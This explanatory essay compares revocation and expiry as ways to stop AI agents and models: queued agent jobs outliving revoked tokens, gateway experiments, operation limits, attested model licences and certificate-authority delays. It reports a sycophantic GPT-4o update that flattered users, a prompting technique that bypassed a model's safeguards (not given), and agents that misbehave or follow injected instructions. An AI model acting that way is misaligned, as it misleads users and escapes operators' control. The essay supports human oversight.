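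All Claude Tag customers share one issuer, so a thief with its signing key could forge a token for any customer's agent. Checking the organisation's name at the gateway wouldn't help, because the thief would put the right name in the token. Anthropic can't revoke identity tokens individually, but it could cancel all the tokens signed with the stolen key by removing that key from its published set. The tokens would stop working as soon as the gateways refreshed their copies of the set.

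Key sets still require some long-lived keys. A verifier trusts a downloaded key set because it comes over a secure web connection from the issuer's address, and that connection depends on a website certificate. A service that replaces its signing keys every month may therefore still depend on a root key that is 15 years old. Someone who stole a certificate authority's key and could also divert the verifier's traffic might supply a false key set containing their own key.

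## What keeps running after an AI agent's credential ends?

An issuer that removes a stolen signing key from its published set stops services from accepting new calls with the thief's tokens. Work those services have already accepted can continue. This rarely matters for a program that sends a model a question and waits for the answer, but an AI agent often starts work that goes on without it. It can queue a job, schedule one for next week, reserve goods or money, or pass some of its permissions to other agents. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, calls revocation largely unsolved where agents have passed permissions down a chain.

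### A payment after the shutdown

Suppose an agent is arranging a conference for a company's sales department. It has reserved 200 hotel rooms and queued a message that will trigger a booking program to confirm and pay for them. The operator notices that the agent is misbehaving, cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the process exit. As in Zhu and Wang's example of the queued job, these steps don't stop the payment. The queue accepted the message while the token was still valid, and an hour later the booking program reads it and pays for the rooms.

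An acknowledgement of the cancellation wouldn't have warned the operator. Two common agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), treat cancellation as an attempt, so the acknowledgement doesn't prove that any work has stopped.

The operator could shut down the booking program as well, but other departments may be using it. If the company withdraws only the sales department's authority, the program should still finish jobs from, say, human resources. It shouldn't be able to finish a sales job by relabelling it as one from human resources.

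### A cut-off, fences and messages in transit

Zhu and Wang's remedy begins with a cut-off at the issuer, which keeps a version number for each source of authority. If the sales department's authority is at version 7, the cut-off permanently retires version 7 and raises the number to 8. From then on, the issuer refuses to create, extend or delegate any credential under version 7.

The cut-off doesn't stop jobs already with other services. Each service therefore installs a barrier, which Zhu and Wang call a fence, at the last point where it can still refuse an action. For the hotel, that is just before it takes the payment. Once the fence is in place, the hotel's system refuses anything under version 7, even if the agent queued it before the cut-off. If the system accepted a payment before then, the payment stands, but the system has to produce a receipt for it.

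A message can be missed even when the services sending and receiving it both report no remaining work. The queue might report that it is empty just before another message leaves it, and the booking program might report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. To catch such messages, every message gets its own identifier, and each one sent before the cut-off must match a record that the receiving service accepted it, refused it at the fence or let it expire. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

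A job can continue if another department has independently authorised it. The service must switch the job to that department's current authority in a single step, without changing what the job does. If the job needed approval from both departments, it has to stop.

The operator finally gets one of three answers: the old authority can't cause any new action, something is still running, or the outcome is unknown. If a service doesn't reply, the outcome stays unknown however long the operator waits.

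Zhu and Wang tested this design on a local system with 17 cases. In the main comparison, a worker had already scheduled an action when the operator intervened. The late action went through in both tests with cancellation alone and in the only test with a cut-off but no fence. The service refused it in both tests with a cut-off and a fence. It also refused late actions after a restart and when a second program still held records from before the cut-off. All 17 cases came out as expected. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records.

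The comparison is good evidence that the fence stopped the late action, since the worker's job and its timing were the same each time. But the actions were harmless entries in a local record, and no cloud provider took part, so an operator can't learn from these tests which real services could install a fence.

The guarantee also covers only the services on the operator's list. If a service can't install a fence, report its unfinished work or enforce a reliable expiry, the answer remains "unknown", and a service that stays unreachable can keep it that way indefinitely. The method also doesn't reverse earlier actions. If the hotel took the money a second before its fence was in place, the company has to ask for a refund. Revocation can't remove information either. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* notes that an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents.

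### From the issuer's record to the prevented action

A fence works only if the service learns about the cut-off. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied what happens when that message gets most of the way and then stops. They looked at gateways, which are servers that check an agent's permission before passing its call to a tool such as a database. Gateways often keep a local copy of the permission, so somebody has to tell them when it ends. The researchers divide a revocation into six stages:

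| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed message about it |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway concerned has begun refusing the permission and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set observation period |

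An operator who can see only stages C0 to C3 can't know whether the revocation worked. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 even if every gateway receives the first, while one gateway misses the second and lets a call through. Any rule that relies only on those records gives the same result for both.

To test this, the researchers rented 16 machines from Amazon's cloud. Eight ran gateways. Another ran Keycloak, an open-source identity server, which sent revocation notices as Shared Signals messages. AI providers could also use these messages to cancel API tokens. Two more machines ran receivers, A and B, which each passed the messages on to four of the gateways. The other five ran Keycloak's database, the file and database services that the calls would change, the program that made the calls, and a controller that created the fault.

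The fault was a firewall rule on receiver B that blocked only its control messages to its four gateways. B could still receive messages from Keycloak, and the gateways could still receive calls. After each revocation, the program made 225 calls, each of which would write a file or a database row if a gateway let it through. The researchers counted the files and rows directly rather than relying on the gateways' reports.

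When every message arrived, none of the 225 calls took effect. When a firewall rule kept the message from B's gateways, 112 did, although B had acknowledged and stored the revocation. Once the researchers removed the rule, the gateways received the message and refused every call. The researchers ran this sequence 30 times, then 30 more times on a new set of 16 machines, and got the same numbers each time.

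The figure of 112 follows from the layout. The program sent its calls to the eight gateways in turn, so each got 28, and one gateway under receiver A got the one left over. B's four gateways got 4 × 28 = 112 calls and let them all through, which is 49.78% of the total. If B had served only one gateway, the same fault would have let through 28 calls, or about 12%. Repeating the test 60 times shows that the result is reliable for this layout, but the fraction isn't a rate to expect elsewhere. The fault was also deliberate, so the test gives no estimate of how often receivers lose contact with their gateways.

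Resending the message may be hard. Keycloak also lets receivers ask for waiting messages, but it had marked this one as delivered when B acknowledged it. A repair would have to start from the missing gateway receipts.

### A live agent

The 225 calls were fixed in advance, but a real agent might give up after a refusal or try another tool. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested an agent that chose each call after seeing the result of the last one. The agent came from an existing benchmark and used gpt-4.1-mini, a model far weaker than today's best. It worked on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. The researchers revoked its permission after its first tool call and let it continue.

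When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs. The gateways refused all of them, and nothing changed. When the revocation reached only the receivers' storage, the agent made 344 further calls over 20 runs. All of them got through, and they caused 145 changes to files and databases.

The 145 changes also shouldn't be taken as a typical rate. Four of the 20 runs with the fault produced no changes, because the agent stopped early or made calls that altered nothing. Only 4 of all 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation, passed the benchmark's check for completing the task. A more capable agent might have made many more changes or finished in fewer steps. But the test does show that the gap isn't limited to scripted calls.

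The researchers also built a monitor that reports a revocation as complete only after stage C5. They tested it on eight cases they had designed, only one of which was a complete revocation, and it classified all eight correctly. A simpler rule that treated C3 as completion was wrong in seven cases, and one that waited for receipts from every gateway (C4) was wrong in five. In three of those five, a violation had occurred, and in the other two, the evidence about the agent's actions was incomplete.

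### What expiry would have changed

Receiver B's gateways kept accepting the old permission because they received no message to stop. An expiry time would have stopped them even without a message, just as Claude Tag's ten-minute tokens limit the damage if a gateway misses a change. With five-minute tokens, B's gateways would have begun refusing calls within five minutes of the revocation, provided they checked the expiry time and the issuer didn't renew the token.

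The agent's speed determines how many of the 112 calls this would have prevented. At one call a second, all 225 calls take less than four minutes, so a token issued just before the revocation would have let all 112 through. At one call every ten seconds, only the first 30 calls fall within the five minutes, and about 15 of those would have gone to B's gateways.

Expiry wouldn't have stopped the hotel payment, because the booking program never checked the token again. Zhu and Wang treat expiry as proof that old authority has ended only if the service has a trustworthy clock with a known margin of error and the expiry also covers any work that came from the credential. The booking program could store the token with the job and check its expiry date before paying. It would then reject the payment an hour later, along with every legitimate job that had waited more than five minutes.

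Some tasks take much longer than that. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over days or weeks. South considers short-lived tokens tied to a person's session incompatible with such work, and would instead give the agent a lasting identity with which it can keep obtaining credentials. Revoking the current token wouldn't stop a thief who had taken over that identity, because the thief could keep obtaining new credentials for weeks. The organisation therefore has to be able to delete the identity from every connected system.

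Delegation can also extend access beyond a short token lifetime. If three agents in a chain use five-minute tokens, and each of the first two gives the next agent a new token just before its own expires, the last token expires almost 15 minutes after the first was issued. If no token may outlast the one it came from, all three expire within five minutes. Some token formats let an agent make a more restricted copy of its token without contacting the issuer. The copy can't outlast the original, but the issuer may have no record of it and so can't easily revoke it.

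### Limits on the number of operations

South suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, because a time limit alone works poorly for fast agents. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* compares the two limits. If an agent makes *v* calls a second and its token lasts *L* seconds, it can make up to *v* × *L* calls after a revocation. If its credential allows only *n* operations before the agent has to ask the issuer for another, it can make at most *n* calls after a revocation, whatever its speed.

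In a simulation, a limit of 50 operations cut the fast agent's 6,000 unauthorised calls to 50. Sending the revocation directly to the agent allowed 500, because the message took five time steps to arrive and the agent made 100 calls in each. These results follow from the formulas, since the agent's speed never changed. In another simulation, with ten slower agents at a bank, the operation limit did no better than expiry, allowing 32 unauthorised operations on average compared with 30.

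Expiry can be the tighter limit for a slow agent. A five-minute token and a limit of 50 operations allow the same number of calls if the agent makes one every six seconds. A slower agent's token expires before it makes 50 calls. With only the operation limit, an idle agent could keep a credential with 50 unused operations for months. Using both limits caps unauthorised calls at the smaller of the operation limit, *n*, and the call rate times the token's lifetime, *v* × *L*.

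An agent limited to 50 operations per credential has to contact the issuer for 2% of its operations, and a limit of 10 raises that to 10%. Lower limits reduce the possible damage but come close to checking every operation. Even then, an agent can delete a database in a single operation. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so ten sub-agents with 50 operations each can carry out 500.

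Something other than the agent has to count the calls, because an attacker who controls the agent could ignore its counter. If several gateways accept the same credential, they need to share one count. With a separate limit of 50 at each gateway, all 112 calls in the 16-machine test would have gone through, because no gateway received more than 29.

### Checks at the moment of effect

A queued job stops only if something rechecks its authority just before it runs. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker, a program that does this for agents that change cloud systems. The agent never holds the credential for the change. It submits a signed approval to the broker, which checks that no one has revoked the approval, then creates a temporary credential and makes the change.

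In the test, the researchers queued approved jobs and then revoked the approvals. The broker checked for new revocations every five seconds and was refusing all the jobs after an average of 2.6 seconds and a maximum of 5.2. The whole process added 28 milliseconds to each action on Kubernetes and 137 on Amazon's cloud. Most of that delay came from creating the temporary credential and checking whether the target system had changed. Checking the approval's signature and terms took less than a third of a millisecond.

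| Method | What the agent can still do after revocation | Added delay | If the issuer is unreachable | A job already in a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute token | Any number of calls for up to five minutes | One refresh every five minutes | The agent stops within five minutes | May still run |
| Limit of 50 operations | Up to 50 calls per credential | One refresh every 50 operations | The agent stops after at most 50 more calls | May still run |
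| Check at the moment of effect | Any number of actions for about five seconds | 28 to 137 milliseconds per action | The service refuses actions once its revocation data is too old | The service refuses it if it learns of the revocation in time |

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* compares five-minute tokens with two ways of checking that a token is still valid. A service can ask the issuer, which adds a network request to each transaction, or it can check every grant in the chain of delegation, which takes longer the more agents there are. The paper describes the network request as acceptable in most cases. With its five-minute tokens, an agent that runs all year needs about 105,000 refreshes. Agents refresh these tokens only when they expire, so even a brief outage can interrupt an agent.

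Checking every action makes legitimate work depend on the revocation service. Liu and colleagues compared the options in a simulation where the operator's messages failed to reach a fifth of 1,000 gateways. Gateways that checked every request and refused it when the check could not be completed lost 20% of legitimate access. Allowing those requests avoided the loss but, like soft-fail in browsers, could let revoked credentials through. Both approaches took 600 messages per gateway. Having gateways read a revocation log at regular intervals took only about six messages each, but let through about 51 calls per gateway after revocation.

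The best method sent revocations directly to the gateways and gave them an independent way to recover any they missed. It let through 0.9 revoked calls per gateway and took eight messages. When the researchers cut off half of the gateways, the figures rose to 1.7 calls and 9.5 messages, above the 8.1-message limit they had set beforehand. Tokens that expired after 60 seconds also failed the researchers' criteria, because a gateway that lets a token expire produces no evidence that it learned of the revocation.

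An operator can set different rules for different actions. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes checking for revocation when an agent's request is approved and again when it is carried out, and refusing high-consequence actions if up-to-date revocation data isn't available. Under this rule, the conference agent could keep using a short-lived token to search for hotels during an outage, but the payment for 200 rooms would have to wait.

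## Can expiry withdraw a model that misbehaves?

When a hotel's system refuses the conference agent's payment, it stops one action under one permission. If the fault lies in the model behind the agent, the same behaviour can appear in every other product that uses the model, and there is no stolen credential to cancel or forged signature to reject. Who can end the model's use depends on whether it runs on the provider's own servers, on other people's machines, or on machines that need somebody's permission to run it.

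### Models on the provider's servers

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, finishing the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched the early reactions for two days and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

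The rollback therefore took about one day out of five. OpenAI spent most of the rest noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Some expert testers had warned before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, users in a small trial had liked the update, and none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI went ahead.

An expiry date would have added little. Suppose OpenAI's servers had needed a new 24-hour permission each day to run the updated model. An automatic system would have renewed it on Friday and Saturday, when nobody had yet concluded that anything was wrong. After Sunday's decision to roll back the update, the permission could have lasted up to another day, about as long as the rollback took.

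In June 2026, the US government, rather than the developer, decided that a model should be withdrawn. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later it received a government order to suspend access by all foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had not misbehaved on its own, but Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting it that bypassed some of its safeguards and led it to identify software flaws.

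Anthropic removed both models that evening. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces its status notice, timed at 00:50 on 13 June. If that is UTC, the notice appeared three and a half hours after the order, though access may have ended earlier. Amazon also sells access to Claude, and Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut off those customers. Amazon's notice came 36 minutes after Anthropic's, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

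According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order covered only foreign nationals, but the company suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. An API key identifies a customer's account, which may serve thousands of people in many countries, so a provider that can end access quickly may still be unable to end it only for the people it needs to cut off.

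Withdrawing a model also may not stop the agents that use it. The software company Notion switched its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to IsDown's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026). That is a good outcome if the fault was in the model, but if the cause was prompt injection, the replacement may follow the same injected instructions with the same permissions.

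Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. A provider that handles every request can therefore withdraw one behaviour and leave the rest of the model running. Anthropic also reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in the report. If so, the suspension removed little that an attacker couldn't get from other models.

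A provider can also be slow to act when the harm is already public. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Nolan (2026) reported that researchers had found it producing thousands of images an hour without the consent of the people shown. On 9 January, xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers on the social network X. By then the problem had been notorious for weeks, and the separate Grok app still let people generate pictures without subscribing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Later that month, after Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and California had opened an investigation, xAI said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. PBS reported that this rule also covered subscribers.

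At 1,000 images an hour, the low end of "thousands", each week of delay adds 168,000 images. xAI controlled the servers throughout, so a shorter-lived credential would have made no difference.

### Ten harmful calls a minute

Suppose an agent with genuine credentials begins making ten harmful calls a minute. Let *D* be the number of minutes before its operator notices and decides to stop it, and *W* the number of minutes that its permission still works after that decision. The number of harmful calls is

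10 × (*D* + *W*).

If the operator can revoke the permission immediately, *W* is close to zero. If the permission can only expire, the operator refuses the next renewal and waits for the current token to expire. As with theft, a one-hour token has 31 minutes left on average and a ten-minute token has 6.

| Time to notice and decide | Immediately revocable | Ten-minute token, mean | One-hour token, mean |
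|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 calls | 110 calls | 360 calls |
| 1 hour | 600 calls | 660 calls | 910 calls |
| 2 days | 28,800 calls | 28,860 calls | 29,110 calls |

In the worst case, the decision comes just after a renewal, and the agent makes 100 further calls with a ten-minute token or 600 with a one-hour token.

Replacing one-hour tokens with ten-minute ones prevents 69% of the harmful calls if the operator reacts within five minutes, but less than 1% if the operator takes two days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Short lifetimes therefore help most when the operator already has good monitoring.

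At ten calls a minute, a thief with a copied ten-minute token could make at most 100 calls before it expires, but a misbehaving agent that keeps renewing its token makes 14,400 calls a day until somebody intervenes.

When detection is slow, screening each call stops more harmful calls than expiry under either lifetime. If a filter blocked 99% of the harmful calls, 288 would get through in two days. But a filter catches only what its makers built it to detect, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the update.

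### Copies on other people's machines

After the GPT-4o rollback, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model in the same way. A developer can sign published weights with an expiry date, but whoever runs the weights chooses the program that loads them, and most such programs don't check for a date or a list of withdrawn models.

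Rivest's point that the verifier bears the loss, and so has a reason to check, also holds for some faulty models. A company whose coding model inserts security flaws into its software will want to know about them, and will probably act on a warning. But a person who uses an image model to make abusive pictures of someone else loses nothing by keeping it, so they have no reason to install software that would refuse to load it.

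Withdrawing a model can achieve little once other people have copies, as happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the web image collection from which the model's training data came, included links to child sexual abuse material. It recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safety measures. In August 2024, Runway removed its copy of the model from Hugging Face without a public explanation. Other users had kept the files, and a copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under another account. Software that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until its owners pointed it to the new copy.

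The model's licence reserved the right to restrict use remotely if somebody broke its terms. But nothing in the files could carry out such a restriction, so the clause could only support a claim in court.

A hub can still delist a model, which makes it harder to find and stops programs that download it each time they start. Delisting works best before many people have copied the files, and when other hubs do the same. The hub can also replace the model's page with a warning that explains why it was removed. Without one, people who follow an old link are likely to think the page is broken and look for another copy.

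The maker can put the bad files on a deny list, though this misses altered copies. It can also contact the users it knows about, such as companies that have registered for support, and refuse to sign later versions built on the faulty model. Users who insist on the maker's signature will then move to a sound version when they next update. The refusal doesn't affect people who have adapted the old model themselves, because they can sign their own versions.

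None of these measures stops someone who wants to keep using their copy of the model. Before publishing the weights, a developer has to decide whether it may need to withdraw the model later.

### Legal duties to withdraw

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Article 3 defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to have a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled after it has reached deployers, the organisations that use it in their work. Taking weights off a hub is thus a withdrawal, and disabling the copies people have downloaded would be a recall.

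The EU AI Act places its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and must tell the distributors and deployers. Under Article 26, if deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

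Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act can also order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law requires it. For the agent above, 15 working days is normally three weeks, or about 302,000 harmful calls. An authority can set a much shorter deadline if it knows the provider can switch the system off in an hour.

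Under separate rules for general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article makes no exception for open weights. But the definition of recall covers measures that aim to disable a system, whether or not they succeed. If the same meaning applies to models, a developer might satisfy a recall request by issuing warnings and delisting the model while thousands of copies keep running.

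The Act uses both expiry and revocation for one kind of certificate, which some high-risk systems must get from an independent assessor called a notified body. Article 44 limits these certificates to four or five years, depending on the type of system, and requires a new assessment for renewal. The notified body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate early. Most high-risk systems outside regulated products don't need one, because their providers may assess them internally. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

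The United States instead used an export-control order against Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release a new one. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Limiting the first users this way means fewer people lose access if the model has to be withdrawn.

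### Weights that need permission to run

A developer can keep some control over a model on other people's machines if it never gives them the weights in readable form. It encrypts the files and releases the decryption key for a limited time, only to hardware that can prove what software it is running. This proof is called attestation. A renewable licence for a model could work as follows:

1. The developer sends the customer the encrypted weights and keeps the key on its own server.
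2. The customer's machine starts an approved program in a protected area of its processors, which the machine's owner cannot read or change.
3. The processor produces a signed statement that identifies the hardware and the program. It signs with a private key that the manufacturer built into it.
4. The developer's server checks the statement and decides whether the customer may still use this model.
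5. If so, the server sends the decryption key and an end date, encrypted so that only the protected area can read them.
6. The program decrypts the weights and runs the model. On the end date it erases the key and the readable weights, unless the server has renewed the licence.

The developer withdraws the model by refusing all renewals. No message has to reach the customer's machine, and even a disconnected machine stops running the model when its licence ends. Expiry works as withdrawal here because the same program holds the key and enforces the expiry date.

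This works only if each renewal involves a decision. Suppose that licences last for *L*, that the developer reviews the model's behaviour before each renewal, and that each review has a chance *q* of catching the fault. A fault that begins at a random moment waits *L*/2 on average for the first review. Each review that misses it adds another *L*, and on average there are 1/*q* − 1 of those. The mean time before the model stops is therefore

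*L* × (1/*q* − 1/2).

With 30-day licences, the model stops after 15 days on average if every review catches the fault. The average rises to 45 days if reviews catch it half the time, and to 285 days if they catch it one time in ten. An operator who discovers the fault between reviews can refuse the next renewal, but still has to wait for the current licence to end.

Companies already sell the main parts of such a system. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, can run programs in a protected area and attest to them, and Microsoft's Azure can release keys only to attested machines. Customers mostly use these products to keep data or weights secret, so withdrawing a model would be a new use.

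The developer has to trust the chip's manufacturer to protect the keys that sign the statements, and the protected area to keep the weights from the machine's owner. The end date works only if the owner can't change the clock. The customer has to trust the developer to keep renewing the licence. The licence controls only copies that have always been encrypted, so it can't withdraw a model whose weights somebody has already published or stolen.

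### Chips that need a licence

Other proposals put the permission in the chip itself. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that AI chips include a security module that could require an up-to-date operating licence. James Petrie published a simpler design the same year that he called offline licensing. A regulator signs a licence for a particular chip, the chip's built-in software checks the signature, and the chip won't work after the licence expires. The owner can carry the licence to the machine by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

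Petrie thought a software update could add this to some existing chips within about a year, and that the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. He acknowledged that his version would not withstand physical tampering without hardware changes.

A regulator that refuses to renew a data centre's chip licences stops everything running on those chips, including models that work well, whereas refusing to renew a model licence stops only that model. For a chip licence to stop a single model, the chip would also have to identify what it is running, which requires attestation like that described above. Chip licences are therefore better suited to dealing with a company that has broken an agreement than with a faulty model.

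These remain proposals. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, focused on verifying where exported chips are and didn't require operating licences. Nvidia opposes any remote means of disabling its products. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. A government worried about backdoors is unlikely to buy foreign chips with a disclosed means of control.

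Another objection to expiry is loss of service. A 30-day licence that the owner renews on day 20 leaves ten days to fix a failed renewal, far longer than Let's Encrypt's longest recent stoppage, which lasted eight hours. But ten days would not help a customer whose supplier goes bankrupt or whose government falls out with the issuer's. Shorter licences end misuse sooner but leave less time to deal with these failures. With the 30-day licence, a model runs for 20 days on average after the issuer decides to stop it. With a one-day licence renewed every 12 hours, it runs for 18 hours on average, but the customer has only 12 hours to deal with a failed renewal. If the model helps to run a hospital or a power grid, losing it may do more harm than the model's misbehaviour.

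The issuer also becomes a single point of control. Someone who stole its signing key could license any chip, and someone who took over the issuer could stop every chip by issuing no more licences. Requiring several parties to sign each licence, as TUF can for its root keys, makes unauthorised licensing harder but can make it easier to stop the chips. If three of five parties must sign, three refusals stop the chips, but if four must sign, two refusals are enough.

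## Why do organisations delay revocation, and would expiry change that?

Certificate authorities also have to weigh the harm of ending access against the harm of letting it continue. Revoking a certificate can take down a working website whose owner has done nothing wrong.

### 24 hours or five days

Until 2018, a certificate authority had to revoke a certificate within 24 hours for any of 15 reasons. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC006*, which passed without opposition, kept that deadline for the most serious reasons and allowed five days for the rest. It allowed the extra time because some owners couldn't replace a certificate in a day and misuse wasn't imminent.

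| Deadline | Main causes |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | The owner asks for revocation, never authorised the certificate or has lost control of the private key, or the authority can no longer rely on its check of who controls the domain |
| Five days, preferably 24 hours | The certificate breaks the Forum's rules or contains wrong information, or the owner misuses it or loses the right to the domain |
| Seven days | An intermediate certificate has a stolen key or a similar fault |

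Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules (2026), an authority choosing a revocation date should consider the harm to owners and visitors, but the date must fall within the limit. Owners also agree by contract that the authority may revoke immediately. Many owners can't replace a certificate within a day, although Wilson (2025), in *SC-081*, the proposal for 47-day certificates, infers from the 24-hour rule that every owner should be able to.

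### Let's Encrypt leaves a million certificates in place

Domain owners can publish a record naming the authorities that may issue certificates for their domain. On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found that its software sometimes checked these records wrongly. If a certificate covered ten domains that needed a second check, the software checked one of them ten times. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) reports that the authority stopped issuing certificates two minutes after confirming the bug and fixed it about two hours later. But the bug affected about 3 million existing certificates, which Let's Encrypt had until 5 March to revoke.

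*Let's Encrypt* asked for an exemption on Mozilla's public bug tracker, where authorities report their mistakes. It argued that an attacker could have exploited the bug only through an unlikely series of events. Mozilla replied that it doesn't grant exceptions. An authority has to decide for itself whether the harm from revoking on time outweighs the risk to visitors from waiting, and then explain any delay in public.

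By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56%. Owners had already replaced nearly all of these. Let's Encrypt did not revoke the other 1,336,893, most of which were still in use. It feared that visitors who saw an error page would look up how to get past it. At the time, the top Google result for Firefox's error message explained how to turn off revocation checks, and few people would have turned them on again. Other visitors might have learned to ignore security warnings.

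Let's Encrypt conceded that the same argument would apply whenever an authority had to revoke millions of certificates. If so, the largest authorities can't follow the rule when it matters most. Let's Encrypt therefore planned what became ARI, a way to tell owners' software to replace certificates before a revocation.

It also kept revoking old certificates twice a week as owners replaced them. On 4 May, 124,940 remained, compared with the 532,821 it would have expected from expiry alone. The last one stopped being valid on 29 May, 85 days after the deadline.

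### DigiCert and the court order

In July 2024, DigiCert had only 24 hours to revoke the affected certificates, because its mistake concerned domain checks. Customers could prove that they controlled a domain by adding a DNS record with a random name. The name should have started with an underscore, but one of DigiCert's systems sometimes left it out. The mistake affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers (Rowley, *DigiCert*).

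DigiCert publicly described the danger as a tiny chance that the random name would match a real one. A commenter on the bug tracker argued that the underscore had a more important purpose, because some services let anyone create names under the service's domain but reserve those that start with an underscore. Without the underscore, an outsider might have been able to create the record and obtain a certificate for a domain they didn't control.

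At first DigiCert did not expect any delay. It notified customers on the evening of 29 July. The next morning Alegeus, a healthcare financial technology provider, asked a US federal court to stop DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. The court granted a temporary restraining order about 20 hours after Alegeus received the notice, according to the timeline in the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025). To obtain such an order, a company must show, among other things, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm and to win its case.

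The order protected only Alegeus (*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation*, 2024), but DigiCert gave all affected customers until 3 August. In *DigiCert*, a separate report on the delay, Rowley (2024) says many customers hadn't seen the notice in time and some mistook the email for phishing. Most replaced their certificates by hand, and even some with automated systems couldn't do it in a day. The customers that struggled included telecommunications networks, cloud services and healthcare companies. Google's Chrome team agreed that the problems were real, but left the decision to DigiCert.

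One commenter thought DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling anyone, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. It would also have cut off healthcare companies without warning.

DigiCert finished the revocations on 3 August, about five days after its notice. Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* found 33,201 of the certificates in use on the public web on 30 July, and 26,373 still in use on 6 August. Most browsers probably did not detect the revocations, since Chrome's revocation file covered well under 1% of revocations at that time. If all those sites had stopped working for visitors, their owners would probably have replaced the certificates quickly. The revocations may therefore have disrupted sites less than customers feared, while also giving visitors less protection than the rules assume.

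### Entrust

Entrust's mistake in 2024 was much less serious. It omitted a required link to a document describing the company's practices from 26,668 extended validation certificates, which involve closer identity checks. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), Entrust argued that the missing link had no effect on security and proposed changing the rule. It confirmed the mistake on 4 March but knowingly continued issuing faulty certificates until 18 March.

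Entrust had five days to revoke the certificates but took 95. Progress reports in the bug-tracker thread *Entrust* (vanbrouwershaven, 2024) show that only 55% of the certificates were no longer valid by 1 May. Two weeks later, more than 95% of customers had finished, but the rest still had 9,906 certificates, nearly all at financial institutions and airlines.

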